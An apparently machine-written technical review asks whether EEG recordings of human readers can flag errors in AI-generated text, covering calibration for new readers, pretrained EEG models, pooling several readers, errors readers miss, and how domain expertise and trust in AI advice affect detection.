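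Alignment also cannot recover a signal that the recordings barely contain. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) tested 13 methods for identifying which of five vowels a new person was hearing. One apparently used Euclidean alignment. Average accuracies ranged from 19.4% to 21.5%, against 20% for guessing, and none was reliably above chance after correction for the number of tests.

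### A few minutes of labelled data

With some labelled recordings from the new reader, a developer can retrain the whole classifier, adjust its last layer, or move only the threshold. Moving the threshold needs the least data because it changes only one number.

If the scores follow bell curves, the attention model's best threshold for a new reader (94% recall, 6% false alarms) lies midway between the average scores of false and sound sentences. With ten sentences of each kind, which take about five minutes to read, the developer can locate this midpoint to within about 0.22 standard deviations. An error of that size would leave recall between 91% and 96%, and the false-alarm rate between 4% and 9%.

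A new threshold helps much less when the scores for errors and correct words overlap. At the word-level AUC of 0.86, the best threshold catches only 78% of recognised errors and flags 22% of correct words. To improve on that, the developer has to change the classifier, which takes more data.

### Models pretrained on large EEG collections

A model that has learned from thousands of hours of EEG might need fewer labelled recordings from each reader. The best-known example is LaBraM, a neural network with 5.8 million parameters trained on about 2,500 hours of EEG, according to *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026). This training needs no labels. A separate program first converts each short patch of signal from one electrode into a code that summarises its frequencies. LaBraM then receives recordings with some patches hidden and learns to predict their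 codes from the rest. To use it for a new task, a developer adds a small classifier and trains either the classifier or the whole network on labelled examples.

LaBraM was the best classifier in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but it beat a support vector machine by only about three percentage points. Results from larger comparisons are also mixed. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) compared pretrained models on 23 tasks, using at most 40 labelled training recordings per class from each person. The original LaBraM had a mean balanced accuracy of 53.4%, against 44.7% for the same network without pretraining. But on 13 of the 23 tasks, it did not beat the better of two small networks trained from scratch.

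The researchers then trained larger versions on up to 79,910 hours of recordings. Two of these beat the small networks on 16 tasks, and the best version reached a mean of 59.1%. On a task that involved detecting ErrPs, one of the new models scored 11.6 percentage points higher than an earlier pretrained model when only the final classifier of each was trained. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used test results to choose training settings and, for the 59.1% result, which version of the model to report. With further pretraining, that model fell to 57.1%, although it kept getting better at predicting hidden patches.

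Results on other benchmarks are less encouraging. *EEG-Bench* (2025) compared pretrained models with simple classifiers on clinical tasks. For mild brain injury, linear discriminant analysis reached a balanced accuracy of 81% and beat every pretrained model. For schizophrenia, a support vector machine reached 68% and LaBraM 54%. LaBraM did well on several other tasks, though a simple method usually came close.

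*EEGJev* (2026) tested its pretrained model on two datasets that no model in the comparison had trained on. The models had to tell whether a person was imagining moving their left or right hand. The pretrained model stayed at chance, between 49.6% and 52.4%, while an ordinary classifier reached 53.1% to 58.1%.

Some published benchmarks do not test on new people. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) notes that EEG-FM-Bench, another comparison of pretrained models, uses the same people for training and testing in emotion recognition.

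The *EEG Foundation Challenge* (2025), a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested how well models transfer to new tasks and new people. In one task, people watched two flickering patterns and pressed a button when one became more prominent, and the model had to predict their reaction time from EEG. *Behavioral Latency as Weak Event-Time Supervision for EEG Reaction-Time Decoding* (2026), a later study of this task, used EEG from 1,221 people for training, 308 for development and 292 for the final test.

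An average over this many people is much more certain. If scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the average is 0.019 for 27 people and 0.006 for 292. However, reaction time to a flickering pattern is very different from noticing a false sentence, so good results on that task would not show that a model could detect errors in AI output.

For now, developers have little reason to assume that a pretrained model will make calibration unnecessary. A support vector machine or small network takes little compute to train on the same recordings, and any pretrained model should have to outperform it on people and sentences absent from both models' training data.

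### Pooling several readers

Several people can read the same output, and the developer can combine their results. Suppose five readers' classifiers are each right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three are right:

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 = 0.90

The gain depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose instead that everyone gets the same fifth of the items wrong, for example because they all miss a small detail in the photograph. Each reader's classifier can still be right 75% of the time overall if it is right on 94% of the remaining items, but the majority vote can't be right more than 80% of the time.

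| Number of readers | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, a fifth of items wrong for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 9 | 95% | 80% |

Averaging the classifiers' scores keeps more information than counting votes, because a score of 0.9 then has more influence than one of 0.51. For *N* readers whose scores have the same spread, averaging increases the separation between faulty and sound items, relative to the noise, by a factor of

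√(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between two readers' noise. With five readers and an individual AUC of 0.75, independent noise gives a pooled AUC of 0.93. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 0.85.

Pooling makes calibration more important. Suppose two of the five readers have such low scores that their classifiers never flag anything. A majority then flags an error only if the other three all do. If each of those three independently flags 75% of errors, the majority catches only 42%, fewer than any one of them would alone. Putting every reader's scores on the same scale before combining them would prevent this.

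The Tsinghua experiment offers little evidence on how much pooling readers' responses helps. Zhu and colleagues link only one AUC to averaged responses, and it is lower than their main sentence-level result for single new readers, although averaging should have raised it. A clearer test would score each sentence with one, three, five and more held-out readers and plot accuracy against the number of readers. The key presses would also show whether participants often missed the same errors. If most misses fell on the same few sentences, adding readers would do little to catch them.

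## Errors the reader does not notice

EEG can catch more errors than the reader reports only if the brain also responds to errors that the reader accepts. Otherwise, even the best classifier can only reproduce the reader's own judgment, though perhaps sooner and without a key press.

Whether the brain can respond to an error the reader doesn't notice depends on why the reader missed it. Someone who never counted the birds on the fence has nothing in memory that contradicts "five birds", so no brain signal could reveal the error. If someone counted four but reads "five" without comparing the two, their brain might register the conflict without their being aware of it. A reader may also notice the conflict but doubt their memory and accept the sentence.

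### Missed hallucinations in the Tsinghua experiment

Zhu and colleagues compared the averaged responses to missed hallucinations and non-hallucinated words in four time windows and seven regions of the scalp. None of the 28 comparisons was significant, even before correction for multiple testing (lowest p = 0.075). In the central region, where recognised hallucinations had produced the clearest P600 difference (F = 31.6), F was only 1.5 for missed ones.

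The classifiers did no better. The table gives the range of AUCs across the three main models.

| Comparison | Words, same person | Words, new person | Sentences, same person | Sentences, new person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised errors and sound text | 0.91–0.94 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed errors and sound text | 0.49–0.53 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Recognised and missed errors | 0.49–0.55 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.47–0.50 |

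Zhu and colleagues conclude that the brain's response depends on recognising the error, and that mere exposure to false text doesn't produce it.

### Too few missed errors to learn from

The bottom row of the table doesn't fit that conclusion. The classifiers failed to separate missed errors from either recognised errors or sound text. If missed errors looked like sound text in the EEG, they should have been about as easy to separate from recognised errors as sound text was. If they looked like recognised errors, they should have been easy to separate from sound text. At least one failure must therefore come from the classifiers' training rather than from the readers' brain activity.

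The averaged responses to recognised and missed errors differed significantly at the back of the head at 50–120 ms, in the central and parietal regions at 120–280 ms, and in the parietal region at 550–750 ms.

The most likely cause is a shortage of examples, since a typical participant missed only about 7 hallucinations. The two best participants would have missed about 3 each and the weakest about 13, assuming everyone's mistakes split between missed hallucinations and wrongly rejected true sentences in the same proportion as the average participant's.

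When the researchers split one person's data into ten parts, seven missed sentences could fall in at most seven of them, leaving at least three with no missed error to test. All five models they tried seem to have mostly given the more common answer. Recall was between 0% and 12% for missed errors in the comparison with sound text, and between 86% and 100% for recognised errors in the comparison with missed ones.

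A better test would take the classifier that already separates recognised errors from sound text and apply it to the missed errors, without training on them. The 27 participants together missed about 190 hallucinations and correctly accepted about 1,300 true sentences. With that many recordings, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.02, so an AUC of 0.57 would be distinguishable from chance.

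The test sentences would have to be absent from the training data, so that the classifier couldn't recognise them. The existing results offer some evidence that it wasn't doing this. In the cross-subject test of missed errors against sound text, every missed error came from a false sentence and every sound item from a true one, so a classifier that recognised sentences should have done well, but the AUC never exceeded 0.57. However, for each false sentence, the training data held only about three recordings in which the reader missed the error, compared with about 23 in which the reader noticed it, so the classifier had much less chance to learn the sentences.

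### How large an effect the averages could hide

The averaged responses are limited by the same shortage. Zhu and colleagues calculate that 27 participants gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d_z = 0.462 or larger, where d_z is the average difference between two conditions divided by its spread across participants. From this they infer that no medium-to-large effect exists. That inference is too strong, because a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect would still miss it one time in five. The 0.462 figure also looks optimistic. The standard calculation for a two-sided test gives 0.56, and at 0.462 the chance of detection is only about 64%, before any correction for multiple testing.

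An effect measured as d_z also shrinks when the averages are noisy. Suppose recognised errors raise the P600 by 2 microvolts and each trial carries 10 microvolts of noise. Averaging 53 recognised errors leaves 1.4 microvolts of noise, and averaging 7 missed ones leaves 3.8. To match the d_z of 1.08 observed for recognised errors, the response itself must also vary between people by about 1.2 microvolts. If missed errors evoked half the response, 1 microvolt, then

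d_z = 1 / √(1.2² + 3.8²) = 0.25

An experiment with 27 people would detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time. The Tsinghua data therefore make it unlikely that missed errors evoke a much larger response than recognised ones, but they can't rule out a response half as large.

In the parietal region at 120–280 ms, missed errors may instead have evoked a smaller response than sound words, although the difference is not significant (p = 0.08). Recognised errors evoked a significantly larger response than missed errors (p = 0.002) but not than sound words (p = 0.07), even though the averages for missed errors are noisier. Wandering attention could explain this pattern, because an inattentive reader misses more errors and responds less to every word, true or false. Part of the difference between recognised and missed errors may then reflect how alert the reader was.

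### Did the readers register the conflict anyway?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers subconsciously register the mismatch even in hallucinations they miss. In their data, the N400, a brain response at about 400 ms, did not differ significantly between recognised and missed hallucinations. They propose that readers still reach the wrong answer because their early attention and later re-analysis are weak.

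The N400 difference between recognised and missed errors narrowly missed significance. Before correction, five of the seven regions had p-values between 0.027 and 0.041. The correction multiplies the highest of these five by the number of regions divided by its rank (0.041 × 7/5 = 0.057) and gives the other four the same value. The P600, which the researchers treat as the stage that fails, had nearly the same result, with corrected p-values of about 0.064 in most regions and 0.038 in one. The difference between 0.057 and 0.038 is too small to show that one stage worked and the other did not.

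If readers had registered the conflict, missed errors should also have evoked a larger N400 than correct words. In the central region, where the N400 difference for recognised errors was clearest, the p-value for missed errors versus correct words was 0.56. The suggestion that readers detect errors subconsciously and the conclusion that exposure alone has no effect both rest on non-significant comparisons, and the data are too sparse to decide between them.

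### Anomalies that readers overlook

Psychologists can reliably make people miss errors they have the knowledge to catch. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, a paper on this illusion, Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it with four such questions, and people who knew the facts still gave the mistaken answer 52.3% of the time. When the researchers turned the questions into statements to judge true or false, with the wrong name at the beginning, the rate fell to 26.5%. The rate can also be higher with other questions. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) reports that nearly 90% of people answered "yes" when asked whether a man can marry his widow's sister.

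Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, recorded ERPs to anomalies of this kind, such as the question of where to bury the survivors of an air crash. "Survivors" fits the topic so well that readers easily overlook the problem. The anomalies in these English sentences evoked a late positive wave but no N400 effect. A later German version with spoken sentences found both responses to anomalies that listeners detected, so the missing N400 may depend on the language or on how the sentences are presented. If the finding holds for English text, the N400 is a poor measure of unconscious detection of well-fitting errors, because even conscious detection may not affect it.

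Bohan, a co-author of that study, had compared detected and missed anomalies in his doctoral thesis, using one ERP experiment and four eye-tracking experiments. Detected anomalies severely disrupted people's eye movements and evoked a late positive wave. In both kinds of recording, he also found some signs that people had unconsciously processed anomalies they missed, but he describes these effects as weak and in need of replication. This is the closest parallel to missed hallucinations in text, but developers could not rely on these effects to detect them.

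The brain can respond to a person's own mistakes even when the person doesn't notice them. Navarro-Cebrian, Knight and Kayser (2013) recount in *Error-Monitoring and Post-Error Compensations* that early studies found the error-related negativity, a wave that follows one's own errors, to be equally strong for noticed and unnoticed errors. But this response depends on a comparison that a misled reader may be unable to make. Dumsky (2025) explains in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* that the main theories of the wave all assume that the brain has a representation of the correct response. Someone who presses the wrong key by accident has one, but a reader who hasn't checked an AI's claim may not. Researchers have linked a later positive wave, 200 to 500 ms after the mistake, to awareness of the error or confidence in the response, so it would be of little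 use for finding errors that the person doesn't notice.

### AI-generated faces

Experiments with fake faces provide the best-known evidence that brain activity can contain information people can't report. In *Are you for real?*, Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022) recorded the EEG of 22 people while showing them a rapid stream of real and AI-generated pictures, at five per second in the slower of two conditions. The viewers only had to press a button when a dot in the middle of the screen turned red, and they learned only afterwards that some pictures were fake.

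The researchers trained a classifier on each person's recordings and tested it on faces left out of training. For realistic fakes, accuracy rose above chance at about 170 ms, peaked at 52.1% at about 200 ms, and returned to chance after 240 ms. When the researchers turned the faces upside down, which disrupts normal face perception, the classifier could no longer tell realistic fakes from real faces.

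A separate group of 50 people saw the upright realistic fakes and real faces online for a fifth of a second each and judged whether they were real. They called 63% of the fakes fake, but also 69% of the real faces. Moshel and colleagues measured their ability to tell the two apart with d′, which converts both rates to positions on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(0.63) − z(0.69) = 0.33 − 0.50 = −0.17

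A negative d′ means that people could tell the faces apart slightly but tended to swap the labels, whereas a d′ of zero would mean that they could not tell them apart. Reversing all their answers would make them right 53% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier at its peak. On these figures, the EEG contained no more information about which faces were fake than people's answers did.

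The classifier's accuracy of 52.1% is very low for a detector. If it were equally accurate for both kinds of face, it would flag 521 of 1,000 fakes and 479 of 1,000 real faces. Reaching 90% accuracy would take about 590 recordings of responses to the same face, assuming the noise in each was independent. The University of Sydney's *Your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you* (2022) nevertheless announced that people's brains can detect fakes that people cannot.

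Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, found larger differences in averaged responses. They analysed data from 26 people who saw 220 real and 220 AI-generated faces while watching for occasional bluish faces. The P300, a positive wave they measured at 250–350 ms, averaged 5.55 microvolts for AI-generated faces and 4.91 for real ones. In an earlier test, 25 other people had identified only 33% of the AI-generated faces as artificial.

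The brain may have responded this way because the AI-generated faces looked more attractive and familiar, not because it detected that they were fake. Other raters, who didn't know that some faces were artificial, found the AI-generated ones more attractive (3.12 compared with 2.31 on a five-point scale) and more familiar. Proverbio and Dosaikina themselves link the larger waves to familiarity and aesthetic appeal.

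The comparison between faces and false statements is also limited because an AI-generated face contains visual traces of how it was made, such as unusual symmetry. The visual system may respond to these traces whether or not the viewer knows what they mean. The word "ball" looks the same whether the dog in the photograph carried a ball or a stick, so the brain must compare the word with the photograph before it can respond to the falsehood.

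Eye movements are cheaper to record, but they have not solved the problem either. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants and found no gaze pattern that distinguished AI-generated material across text, images and video. People had trouble identifying realistic synthetic media even when they inspected it closely.

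### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment needs many more missed errors from each person. False statements like those about Moses could supply them. At a miss rate of 26.5%, a person reading 200 of these would miss 53 errors, as many as a typical Tsinghua participant *recognised*. Reading them mixed with 200 true statements, at ten seconds per statement, would take a little over an hour, preferably split between two sessions. Under the assumptions above, the experiment would then need about 29 people for an 80% chance of detecting a response half as large as normal, compared with about 126 if each person missed seven errors.

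Miss rates vary between people, so some would still contribute too few missed errors. Batterink (2013) studied grammatical errors that readers fail to detect, starting with 45 participants and analysing only those with enough trials. The experimenter could also raise the miss rate by giving readers something else to remember, since Bohan found that mental load affects how many anomalies people detect. Readers would need to carry the same load while reading true statements, or the classifier might learn to detect the load.

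After the recording, researchers should use a questionnaire to check whether each reader knew the relevant facts, as in Bohan's experiments. They can then analyse errors that contradict the reader's knowledge separately from errors the reader could not have recognised. A brain response only to errors that contradict the reader's knowledge would support unconscious detection.

Readers should also rate their confidence after every answer. A person who accepts a statement while suspecting that something is wrong has partly noticed the error, and a rating would reveal that without EEG. *Neural Correlates of Subjective Awareness and Unconscious Processing* similarly separated awareness from accuracy, using barely visible targets. Participants first had to choose where the target was, then reported whether they had been aware of it, so the researchers could compare aware and unaware trials with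 equally correct choices. In the reading experiment, the important comparison is between false and true statements that people accepted with full confidence.

The researcher would then test two classifiers on statements and people not used in training. They would train the first on noticed errors and correct statements, to test whether missed errors evoke a weaker version of the usual response. They would train the second on missed errors and correct statements, because an unconscious response might look quite different. If neither classifier could tell missed errors from correct statements better than chance with this much data, developers could reasonably treat missed errors as undetectable with EEG.

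A positive result would matter most where people miss many errors. The Tsinghua readers missed about 12% of hallucinations, so even a perfect detector of missed errors could have added only about 12 percentage points to recall. For readers who miss half the errors, it could add as many as 50 points.

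## Choosing the readers: what domain expertise changes

A developer can catch more errors with EEG by improving the classifier or by recruiting readers who recognise more errors. Specialists probably recognise a larger share of the errors in their field, which raises *r* in the recall formula. Their brains may also respond to an error more strongly or at a different time, which could change *d*, the share of recognised errors that the classifier flags.

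No published EEG experiment appears to have compared experts with lay readers on hallucinated AI text. Zhu and colleagues used a picture task that needed little prior knowledge, and left the study of specialists to future work. The nearest evidence comes from studies of programmers, physicians and fans of a fictional world.

The choice of reader affects how many errors a model can detect from brain signals. The attention model in the Tsinghua experiment flagged 74% of the errors that new readers recognised. If it did equally well on medical text and never flagged an error the reader missed, its recall would be 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.67 with readers who recognise 90% of errors, and 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37 with readers who recognise 50%.

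### Knowledge makes true statements easier to read

Psychologists have used the Harry Potter stories to study how knowledge affects the N400, because people's knowledge of the stories varies widely and a short quiz can measure it. Troyer and Kutas (2017), in *It's all in your head*, recorded EEG from 40 students who read 108 pairs of sentences about the stories and 108 about everyday topics. One pair stated that the character Peter Pettigrew changes his shape, and that he takes the form of a rat (true in the books) or a dog (false). Afterwards, the students answered ten multiple-choice questions about the books.

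Students who did better on the quiz showed a larger difference in the N400 between false and true endings (r = 0.46). Quiz scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation between students (r² = 0.21). Knowledge of the stories had no measurable effect on responses to the everyday sentences.

The difference grew because knowledgeable students had a smaller N400 after *true* endings. Their response to false endings was about the same as everyone else's. To someone who doesn't know the story, "rat" and "dog" are equally unexpected, so both produce a sizeable N400.

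Expertise may therefore reduce a monitor's false alarms more than it strengthens the response to errors. Suppose an expert's N400 measures 2 microvolts after true words and 5 after false ones, while a lay reader's measures 5 after both. A threshold of 3.5 separates true from false words perfectly for the expert but flags every sentence the lay reader sees. So a classifier trained on specialists could fail badly on the general public, even with perfect recordings.

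The results for the later part of the wave are less encouraging. Unexpected endings to the everyday sentences evoked a larger positive wave at 500–750 ms, but false endings to the Harry Potter sentences did not. If anything, the difference went the other way (p = 0.08). In the Tsinghua experiment, the late wave was the clearest sign of a recognised error. The results may differ because the Tsinghua participants had to judge every sentence, while these students were only reading for comprehension. If so, part of the late response comes from the task of judging, and expert readers who simply read might not produce it.

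Troyer and Kutas then had 41 students read 172 sentence pairs, all true in the books, and report after each pair whether they had already known the fact. Students with high quiz scores reported knowing 80% of the facts, and those with low scores 38%. When students reported not knowing a fact, the more knowledgeable ones had a smaller N400 and a more positive late wave. Troyer and Kutas suggest that these readers keep searching their memory for something they feel they ought to know.

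This could cause a type of false alarm that occurs only with experts. A cardiologist who reads a true but unfamiliar claim about the heart may produce a late positive wave while trying to relate it to what they already know, and a classifier could wrongly label that wave as a response to an error.

Students' reports of what they know may be biased, since a devoted fan might set a different standard for "knowing" a fact. In *Nuances of knowing*, Troyer, Kutas and colleagues therefore had participants complete each sentence before the recording, and sorted the facts by whether the answer was right. Participants who knew the stories better still had a smaller N400 and a larger late wave for facts they did not know.

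### Wrong words that fit the topic

A language model's mistakes usually sound relevant, so it matters how experts respond to words that are wrong but related to the topic. *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials dissociate general reading experience* (Troyer, 2026) describes an experiment with three kinds of ending. For example, an item about who runs the main bank in the wizarding world ended with "goblins" (correct), "werewolves" (wrong but related) or "Alohomora" (a spell, unrelated). The N400 was smallest after the correct word, intermediate after the related one and largest after the unrelated one.

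Two differences grew with knowledge: the gap between unrelated and correct words, and the gap between unrelated and related words. A monitor for plausible hallucinations depends on a third difference, between related and correct words. It can be calculated from the other two:

related − correct = (unrelated − correct) − (unrelated − related)

Because both terms on the right grow with knowledge, their difference could grow, shrink or stay the same. Suppose a novice has gaps of 2 and 1 microvolts, which leaves 1 microvolt to detect. An expert with gaps of 4 and 2 has a signal twice as large, but an expert with gaps of 4 and 3 has no advantage. In the second case, the expert's knowledge has brought "werewolves" to mind almost as readily as "goblins". The expert may well know the word is wrong, but a classifier that relied on the N400 would gain little from that knowledge.

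Troyer also compared four measures of the readers' background: their quiz scores, how often they had read each book, how often they had seen each film, and their general reading experience. The measures specific to Harry Potter predicted the brain responses better than general reading experience did, and film-watching best predicted the response to related wrong words. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a general measure such as years of education is a poor substitute for testing knowledge of the subject.

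### Programmers looking for bugs

Code offers a closer parallel to professional work, because AI systems write much of it and people have to check it. In one EEG experiment, 45 programmers of varying skill read 160 lines of Python, piece by piece, and judged whether each line was acceptable. Some lines broke Python's rules, and others were valid but combined mismatched elements, such as a variable whose name did not suit its contents.

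Lines of code that broke the rules evoked a P600, which was larger in more skilled programmers. This is the best evidence that expertise can strengthen the response to an error. Odd but valid lines evoked an N400 whose size did not depend on skill, even though more skilled programmers were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept these lines (p = 0.051). A classifier that used the N400 could therefore flag code that the programmer knows will run.

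Software already detects broken rules, so the bugs that people have to find are usually in code that runs but does the wrong thing. An fMRI experiment, which measured blood oxygen throughout the brain, studied these bugs with 20 software professionals experienced in code inspection. They searched three C programs in which the researchers had placed 15 realistic bugs, and marked a line when they first suspected a bug and again when they were sure.

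On average, programmers took ten seconds to go from suspecting a bug to being certain of it. A programmer may also suspect a line only after reading another one further down, so it is hard to decide which second of EEG to analyse. Fifteen bugs in up to 40 minutes of inspection would give a classifier very few examples.

Activity in the insula, a region involved in decisions under uncertainty, predicted how precise a programmer's bug reports were. But an exploratory comparison showed no difference in brain activity between correct and mistaken suspicions. The first result concerns differences between people, so it might help identify careful inspectors, but it does not show that a brain recording can separate a real bug from a false alarm. The experiment also had no group of novices, so it could not show what expertise changed.

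### Physicians looking at scans

An EEG experiment tested 10 cardiologists and 9 lung specialists for the N170, a negative wave about 170 ms after an image appears that is a sign of visual expertise. Each physician saw both heart traces and chest X-rays, and so was an expert on one type of image and competent with the other. The experiment could compare familiar with less familiar images, but not healthy with diseased lungs, because all the X-rays indicated lung disease. A larger N170 would show that the viewer knows this kind of image, but not whether the viewer has found something wrong in it.

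Behavioural tests suggest that radiologists extract some diagnostic information very quickly. After seeing a chest X-ray for 200 ms, they separated normal from abnormal images with a d′ of 1.0, compared with 2.5 when they could look freely. These figures correspond to about 69% and 89% correct for a viewer who favours neither answer. Much of a radiologist's success therefore comes from searching the image after the first glance, and different viewers find the abnormality at different times during that search. An eye tracker could record when the gaze reached the suspicious area, which would provide the missing starting point for analysing the EEG.

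The design with two groups of specialists would suit an experiment on AI text. Cardiologists and lung specialists could read the same AI-generated statements about both fields, with each group serving as lay readers for the other's subject. Comparing each physician's responses across the two fields would remove the effects of differences in skull thickness, age and general education. To find out whether expertise changes *d*, the researcher should compare only errors that both groups recognised. Otherwise, the errors that non-specialists recognised would mostly be obvious ones, which may evoke larger responses.

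### How often professionals catch errors in AI advice

Experts miss errors even without an AI system to mislead them. In 1949, radiologists misread about 33% of X-rays that contained an abnormality. In typical practice, the diagnostic error rate is about 4%, partly because many scans are normal and easy to get right. A specialist's overall accuracy can therefore be high while *r* is much lower.

Wrong advice from an AI system makes the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

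The last column below estimates an EEG monitor's recall, assuming it flags 74% of the errors the radiologists recognised and none they missed. The estimate is only illustrative because nobody recorded the radiologists' EEG.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Illustrative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.15 |
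| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.18 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.34 |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's advice was right. Experience made much difference only when the advice was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly. A developer who chose readers by their accuracy on correct AI output would therefore learn almost nothing about their ability to catch errors.

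The figures in the last column may be too low, because a radiologist could notice that a suggestion was wrong and then choose a different wrong rating. The experiment also does not isolate the harm done by the advice, as a comparison with unaided readers would, since correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the second column. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports such a comparison with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made their decisions less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

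Results were more favourable in a cardiology trial. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers conclude that cardiologists identify hallucinations in most cases, and that physician and model together make fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex or inventing a feature of a heart scan.

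The 6.5% figure includes only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed. If they recognised 80% of the hallucinations and reported no false ones, the true rate was 8.1%. If they recognised half, it was 13%. To measure *r* directly, researchers need to know where the errors are, either by planting them or by having other specialists check every response.

The people who benefit most from an AI system may also be poor monitors of it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a list of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased. A hospital might therefore give the AI system to junior doctors but recruit specialists to read a sample of its output while wearing EEG caps.

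### Trust and checking

A reader who trusts the system checks less, so *r* falls even though the reader's knowledge hasn't changed. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust with only ten correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that language models could increase this effect, because confident, fluent text may seem more certain than it is, but the review found no direct test of this.

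People also defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A lawyer who must open a database to confirm a citation is more tempted to skip the check than someone who only has to remember a photograph. The 88% recognition rate from the picture task is therefore probably too optimistic for professional documents.

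An explanation in ordinary language can help a physician verify a diagnosis, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which adds that research has mostly neglected how such explanations affect decisions. But some evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that explanations can also increase trust in wrong recommendations. A monitor tested on statements without explanations may therefore perform differently when the AI system gives its reasons.

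In principle, EEG could help identify readers who trust an AI system too much. *Detecting Trust Calibration Traits in AI with EEG Signals for Speech Deception* (Tutul, Chaspari and colleagues, 2025) recorded EEG from 50 people who worked with an AI system to judge whether speakers were lying. A model predicted the participants' reported trust from the strength of different brain rhythms, with a correlation of 0.63.

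That correlation is fairly strong, but a monitor has to detect whether the trust is justified. When Tutul and colleagues tried to predict too much trust, too little trust and well-calibrated trust, their F1 scores were only 53–55%. Guessing would score about 33% if the classifier chose among all three at once, but about 50% if it made a separate yes-or-no decision for each. In the second case, their result would be barely better than chance.

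A better version of such a measure could show when the absence of a flag means little. If a careful reader's EEG shows no error response to a sentence, the developer has some evidence that the sentence is correct. The same recording from a reader who accepts everything the system produces provides almost none. For now, a simpler way to tell these readers apart is to plant occasional errors and count how many each reader catches.

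### Recruiting and testing readers

Recognition can fail because the reader lacks the knowledge or because the reader does not use it. Let *k* be the share of errors that contradict something the reader knows, *c* the share of those errors that the reader catches, and *g* the share of the remaining errors that the reader rejects anyway, by guessing or out of general suspicion. Then

r = k·c + (1 − k)·g

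The following readers are invented, but they show why the distinction matters.

| Reader | *k* | *c* | *g* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist who trusts the system | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Careful non-specialist | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

Both readers recognise half the errors, so a score for recognition alone would make them look equally promising. But if the specialist learned to check as carefully as the non-specialist, their *r* would rise to 0.74, while the non-specialist could reach at most 0.55, even by catching every error within their knowledge.

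A developer could recruit and test readers as follows:

1. **Collect output from the field.** Take statements from the kind of AI text that the monitor will check, and have specialists who will not serve as readers identify the errors. Include true statements that are unfamiliar or oddly worded, since experts may respond to those too.

2. **Select readers by performance.** In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2022), a study of 37 participants with EEG and eye tracking, Peitek, Bergum and colleagues recommend grouping programmers by efficacy, meaning speed and correctness, instead of simple measures of experience. For an error monitor, the equivalent is a short test with planted errors. Job titles and years of practice can help to find candidates, but should not decide who qualifies.

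3. **Test knowledge item by item.** Ask each reader an open question about the fact behind every statement, as in *Nuances of knowing*. A test before the EEG session may prime the reader to notice the errors, while one afterwards may pick up false facts the reader has just learned from the text. The developer can hold the test a few weeks before the session and mix in questions about facts that will not appear.

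4. **Reproduce the conditions of use.** Tell readers the same things about the AI system that its real users will hear, and give them the same sources and the same time for checking. If errors are much more common in the test than in everyday use, readers may become unusually suspicious. Measure *r* in a separate test with a realistic error rate, not on the calibration text.

5. **Train the classifier on the people it will monitor.** Recordings from students may not suit senior physicians, whose N400 to true medical statements could be much smaller. If the monitor will serve both specialists and lay readers, hold out some people from each group and report their results separately.

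6. **Record language, age and experience.** *An ERP study on L2 syntax processing* notes that, in people reading a second language, the age at which they learned it, their proficiency and how much they use it can all affect the ERP. Older adults are also less likely than younger ones to predict the next word, and the Tsinghua participants were all 30 or younger. Experienced professionals tend to be older, so a difference between them and students may come from age instead of expertise.

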